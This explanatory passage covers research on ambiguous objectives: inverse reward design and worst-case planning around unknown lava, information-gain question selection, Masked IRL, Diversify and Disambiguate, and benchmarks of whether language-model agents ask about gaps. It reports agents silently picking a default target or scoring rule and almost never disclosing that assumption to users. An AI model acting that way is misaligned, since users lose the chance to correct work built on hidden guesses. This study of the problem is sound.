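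Here w̃ is the set of weights in Alice's reward, and w is a candidate for the true weights, with prior probability P(w). The list φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses in the training map when it follows Alice's reward, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is correct. A higher β means Alice is better at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so a candidate gains probability only if the behaviour her reward produces scores higher under that candidate than the behaviour the alternatives would have produced.

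Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. In the training map, the robot can take 6 steps along a dirt path or 4 steps along a shortcut with two squares of grass. Alice could write a reward that sends it along either route, and she writes the one for the dirt path. If each grass square really subtracts 2 points, the dirt path is worth 4 and the shortcut 2. If grass is harmless, the shortcut is worth 6. With β = 1, Alice would write the dirt-path reward with 88% probability in the first case and 12% in the second. If the robot considered the two cases equally likely beforehand, it should now be 88% confident that Alice dislikes grass.

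The same calculation gives no information about lava. Neither training route crosses any, so each route's value is the same whether a lava square is worth −20, 0 or 20 points. These three candidate values therefore keep their initial probabilities, and the lack of a lava penalty in Alice's reward is not evidence that lava is safe.

### Planning for the worst case

In deployment, suppose a direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes 10 steps on dirt:

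| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −16 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 4 | 0 |
| Worst of the three | −16 | 0 |

If the three candidates are equally likely, a robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, because the candidates average out to a lava value of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the path ξ with the best worst case:

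ξ* = argmax over ξ of ( min over w of w·φ(ξ) )

This rule selects the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little between the candidates, which also favours the detour here.

The worst case depends on what counts as zero. If the robot measures every plan relative to the direct route, that route is worth 0 under every candidate, and the detour is worth 16, −4 or −24. The differences between the routes are the same as before, but the detour now has the lower worst case, so the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each plan with average behaviour in training. Because the training map contains no lava, this reference point has the same value whatever lava is worth, and the robot takes the detour.

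Abdel Sadek and colleagues minimised regret in training. Using regret avoids the problem of choosing a zero point, but it leads to a different decision here. The direct route scores at most 16 points below the best plan, while the detour can score as much as 24 points below it, so minimising the largest regret means sending the robot through the lava.

Simulations supported the cautious method. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise each terrain, including lava, and largely avoided lava that a robot following its reward literally crossed. In another, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on a second, and the cautious robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. The method also worked when the robot received only 50 raw measurements per square and had no category for lava. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled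 every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

This protection also makes the robot avoid good things. If the unfamiliar square holds a pot of gold worth 20 points, the robot in the table still takes the detour and gives up 24 points. Using the starting position as the reference point can even make the robot stay there when it knows too little about the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better.

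### Choosing the most informative question

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces ambiguity by asking the designer to compare rewards. In the paper's example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her reward omits the overnight preference but still selects the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop. Inverse reward design can infer from this only that the $7 flight was the best one available. The active method also asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Normal reward design would never have made her compare these flights, because neither is as good as the $7 one. She chooses the second reward, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

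The program picks the question with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the true reward:

information = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer | candidate)

H is entropy, measured here in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the true reward were known, for example because people sometimes answer carelessly.

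Suppose the delivery robot's designer is equally likely to care about scuff marks or not to care. If the designer has a preference, they give the answer that fits it 95% of the time. If they have none, they answer at random. Three possible questions then compare as follows:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the goal were known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right corridor, both 20 steps long? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
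| Deliver the parcel or lose it? | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| A tight turn that scuffs the floor, or a clean route one step longer? | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The robot should ask the third question. The answer to the first is just as hard to predict, but only because the designer doesn't care. If the designer's answer shows that the floor matters, the robot can find out how much by asking further questions with a longer and longer clean route until the designer prefers the tight turn. If the penalty has eight equally likely values and the designer never answers carelessly, three questions that each rule out half the remaining values are enough to identify it.

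Mindermann and colleagues tested their method in flight shopping and a navigation task, each with 20 features and usually a million candidate rewards. After about five questions, even randomly chosen small sets of rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing more informative questions helped further. In another version, the designer set the weights of only a few features while the program fixed the others, because two rewards that differ in many ways can be hard to compare. All the answers came from simulated designers who behaved exactly as the method assumed, so the tests don't show how well real people would answer.

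### Asking about what the teacher neglected

Merker and colleagues start from human demonstrations instead of a written reward. Their robot first sorts the features of a task into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It identifies the first two groups from the statistical variance in the demonstrations, and the third with a language model. With the coffee mug, for instance, the robot might have learned to avoid the laptop, be unsure how close it may come to the human, and treat an apple on the table as irrelevant.

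The robot then adjusts its beliefs before asking anything. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate for the human and assumes that the apple has a weight near zero. It is now mostly uncertain about the human, so the most informative question it can ask is one that shows two movements that differ in their distance from the human. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that.

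In simulation, the adjusted beliefs raised the reward of the robot's chosen movements by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted beliefs and the explanations each improved learning significantly, and combining them gave an extra benefit. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced perceived workload. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features in this study, so they didn't test whether it could find the gaps itself. In simulation, wrongly classing a well-taught feature as neglected made the robot discard useful knowledge and start from a worse position.

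Focusing on a single feature has a drawback too. In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed what the person wanted for that feature, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the feature named in the explanation.

### Ruling features out with language

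An instruction can sometimes remove an ambiguity without a question. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person demonstrates a movement and says something like "Stay away from the laptop". A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. During training, the program adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the reward model if its score changes:

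training loss = error in explaining the demonstrations + λ × change in score under irrelevant noise

The weight λ determines how strongly training discourages the reward model from using those numbers. With this penalty, the reward model can still use them if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence. Deleting the numbers would have been simpler, but if the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward model would lose that information.

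If the person says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. A demonstration that curves around the laptop suggests that the person meant "Stay away from the laptop". If the path avoids several objects, the program keeps every possible completion as training data, so some ambiguity can remain. Hwang and colleagues report that their method performs up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language and demonstrations, and uses up to 4.7 times less data.

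The same approach could help the delivery robot whose training parcels are all red. Given the instruction to follow labels, a program could vary the colour of each parcel and penalise the reward model if its score changed. This is easy if colour is a separate number in the robot's input, but if the robot sees only a camera image, the label and the colour share the same pixels, and the program would need a way to change the colour without changing the label.

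### Training rival solutions and buying a few labels

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) applied a similar idea to image and text classification before most of the work on language models described here. Suppose every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can learn to recognise either the animal or the background and score perfectly on those photos. Training several networks independently doesn't reliably produce both solutions, because each network is likely to learn the simpler one.

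Their method trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. All the heads must label the training photos correctly. The method also encourages their predictions to differ on unlabelled photos from the place where the classifier will be used, by minimising the mutual information between those predictions.

For the delivery robot, suppose the training set also contains blue parcels, which all go to dock 5. Four unlabelled photos show every combination of the two colours and the two docks:

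| Parcel in the photo | Head that reads labels | Head that goes by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red, for dock 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Red, for dock 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Blue, for dock 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Blue, for dock 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mutual information between two heads' predictions is zero when knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. If one head always predicted the opposite of the other, they would disagree on every photo, but the mutual information would be 1 bit because each prediction would reveal the other. Rewarding disagreement alone could therefore produce two heads that rely on the same feature.

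A person then labels the photos on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. In this example, one labelled photo of a red parcel for dock 5 is enough. In experiments where a misleading feature predicted every training label perfectly, the method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two methods of further training did with 128. The method also needs unlabelled examples from that setting. If no photo shows a red parcel for dock 5 or a blue one for dock 3, there are no photos on which the heads can disagree.

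### Whether language models ask

All these methods build the search for ambiguity into the program, but a language model carrying out a task has to notice by itself that its instructions leave something open. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps in data science, where an agent receives a table and has to predict one of its columns.

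The researchers removed one essential piece of information from tasks that had been clear. In 51 tasks, the table contained two plausible columns, "val_1" and "val_2", and the instructions no longer specified which one to predict. In another 61, the target was clear but the instructions didn't specify how the predictions would be scored, which matters because some scoring rules need probabilities and others need yes-or-no answers.

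When the five models had no one to ask, they predicted the wrong target in 39% to 63% of the first set of tasks. They could still have mentioned their assumption in the final answer, but no model invited the user to correct it in more than 4% of the runs examined. In a task about bicycle rentals, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the sum of the two columns. The program ran without errors but scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 when the target was clear.

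In a second set-up, the agent could put one question to a language model that knew the missing information. This recovered much of the lost performance, and in the bicycle task it restored the score to 0.937. How often the agents asked depended heavily on the prompt. A permissive prompt simply allowed one question. A conservative prompt told the agent to ask only if it couldn't work out the answer from the instructions and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The share of tasks in which three of the models asked a question was:

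| Model | Prompt | Target unclear | Target clear | Scoring unclear | Scoring clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissive | 98% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Conservative | 96% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Permissive | 98% | 51% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Conservative | 94% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Permissive | 94% | 65% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | Conservative | 33% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

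Under the conservative prompt, Gemini 3 Flash silently picked a default in 84% of tasks with unclear scoring, but in only 4% of those with an unclear target. Half the questions it did ask in the tasks with unclear scoring were on the wrong topic. An unclear target is probably easier to notice than a missing scoring rule, because an agent has to choose a target column before it can start. However, the two sets of tasks came from different benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the type of ambiguity caused the difference.

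The agents' reasoning suggests that failing to notice ambiguity and failing to disclose it are separate problems. When the scoring rule was missing, the agents almost never mentioned its absence. When the target was unclear, Gemini 3 Flash noted this in 64% of the runs examined, but never presented its choice as something the user could change. Ozer and Nti found the same difference between noticing and disclosing when tests contradicted a task description.

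*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) also found that models rarely ask for clarification, even though they can often recognise ambiguity. The study gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when they had to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

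These figures probably overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success came from tending to call questions ambiguous. The prompt in the other condition also asked for an answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and are much older than those in Stoisser and colleagues' tests. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful, but they didn't test this explanation.

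### When a question is worth asking

Each question takes someone's time, and an agent that asks too many can be as unhelpful as one that guesses. With the permissive prompt, 88% of the questions Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about tasks with a clear target were about style. When the scoring was clear, Gemini 3 Flash mostly asked for things outside the scope of the task, such as modelling advice.

The lava example shows how to work out whether a question is worth asking. Without asking, the robot can earn 4 points on average by taking the direct route or a guaranteed 0 by taking the detour. If it first asks what the unfamiliar square is worth, it can take the detour when the answer is −20 and the direct route otherwise. It then earns 0, 4 or 24 points, an average of about 9.3. Asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than about 5.3 points for a robot that would otherwise have taken the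 direct route, or 9.3 for one that would have taken the detour.

The most informative question isn't always the most useful one, because the answer may not change what the robot does. For instance, the robot doesn't need to ask whether a delivery is worth 1 point or 2 if it would take the same route either way. If two corridors are equally long, a small tie-breaking reward or an arbitrary choice works as well as asking. If many users would run into the same unclear rule, rewriting the rule once takes less effort than asking each of them.

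In the data science tasks, asking was clearly worthwhile. A question was limited to 50 words, while a wrong guess could waste up to 2 hours of computing when the target was unclear and up to 24 hours when the scoring was unclear. But the benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the model that answered in these tests was always available and had the correct information. A busy manager might reply late or not know which column matters. Stoisser and colleagues also point out that real users could answer several questions in a row, which might recover more than a single question did.

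### When the true objective is not among the candidates

Asking questions and acting cautiously both depend on the list of candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work if no candidate comes close to the true reward, for example if the robot sees each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue.

Suppose a square's reward must be a weighted sum of these three colours, with no constant added. The target is yellow, an equal mix of red and green, so its value is the weight for red plus the weight for green. If the target is worth 10 points and green grass −1, red must be worth 11. Every candidate that fits these values therefore gives red lava a higher value than the target. Neither planning for the worst case nor asking which candidate is right helps, because the candidates all agree about lava and none of them penalises it.

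The list can also be too short in less obvious ways. As with He and Dragan's program, a robot whose features leave out the floor will never ask about scuff marks. If two classifier heads both rely on misleading features, collecting labels only identifies the less misleading one.

Considering a wider range of candidate rewards reduces this risk. Mindermann and colleagues allowed the true reward to be more complicated than the ones the designer saw. Their program could learn a reward with hundreds of interactions between features by asking only about simple weighted sums. Merker and colleagues cite methods in which a robot checks how well its candidates explain a person's behaviour and flags any behaviour they can't explain. If the designer keeps choosing a longer route that is worse under every candidate, the robot should ask an open question about what it is missing.
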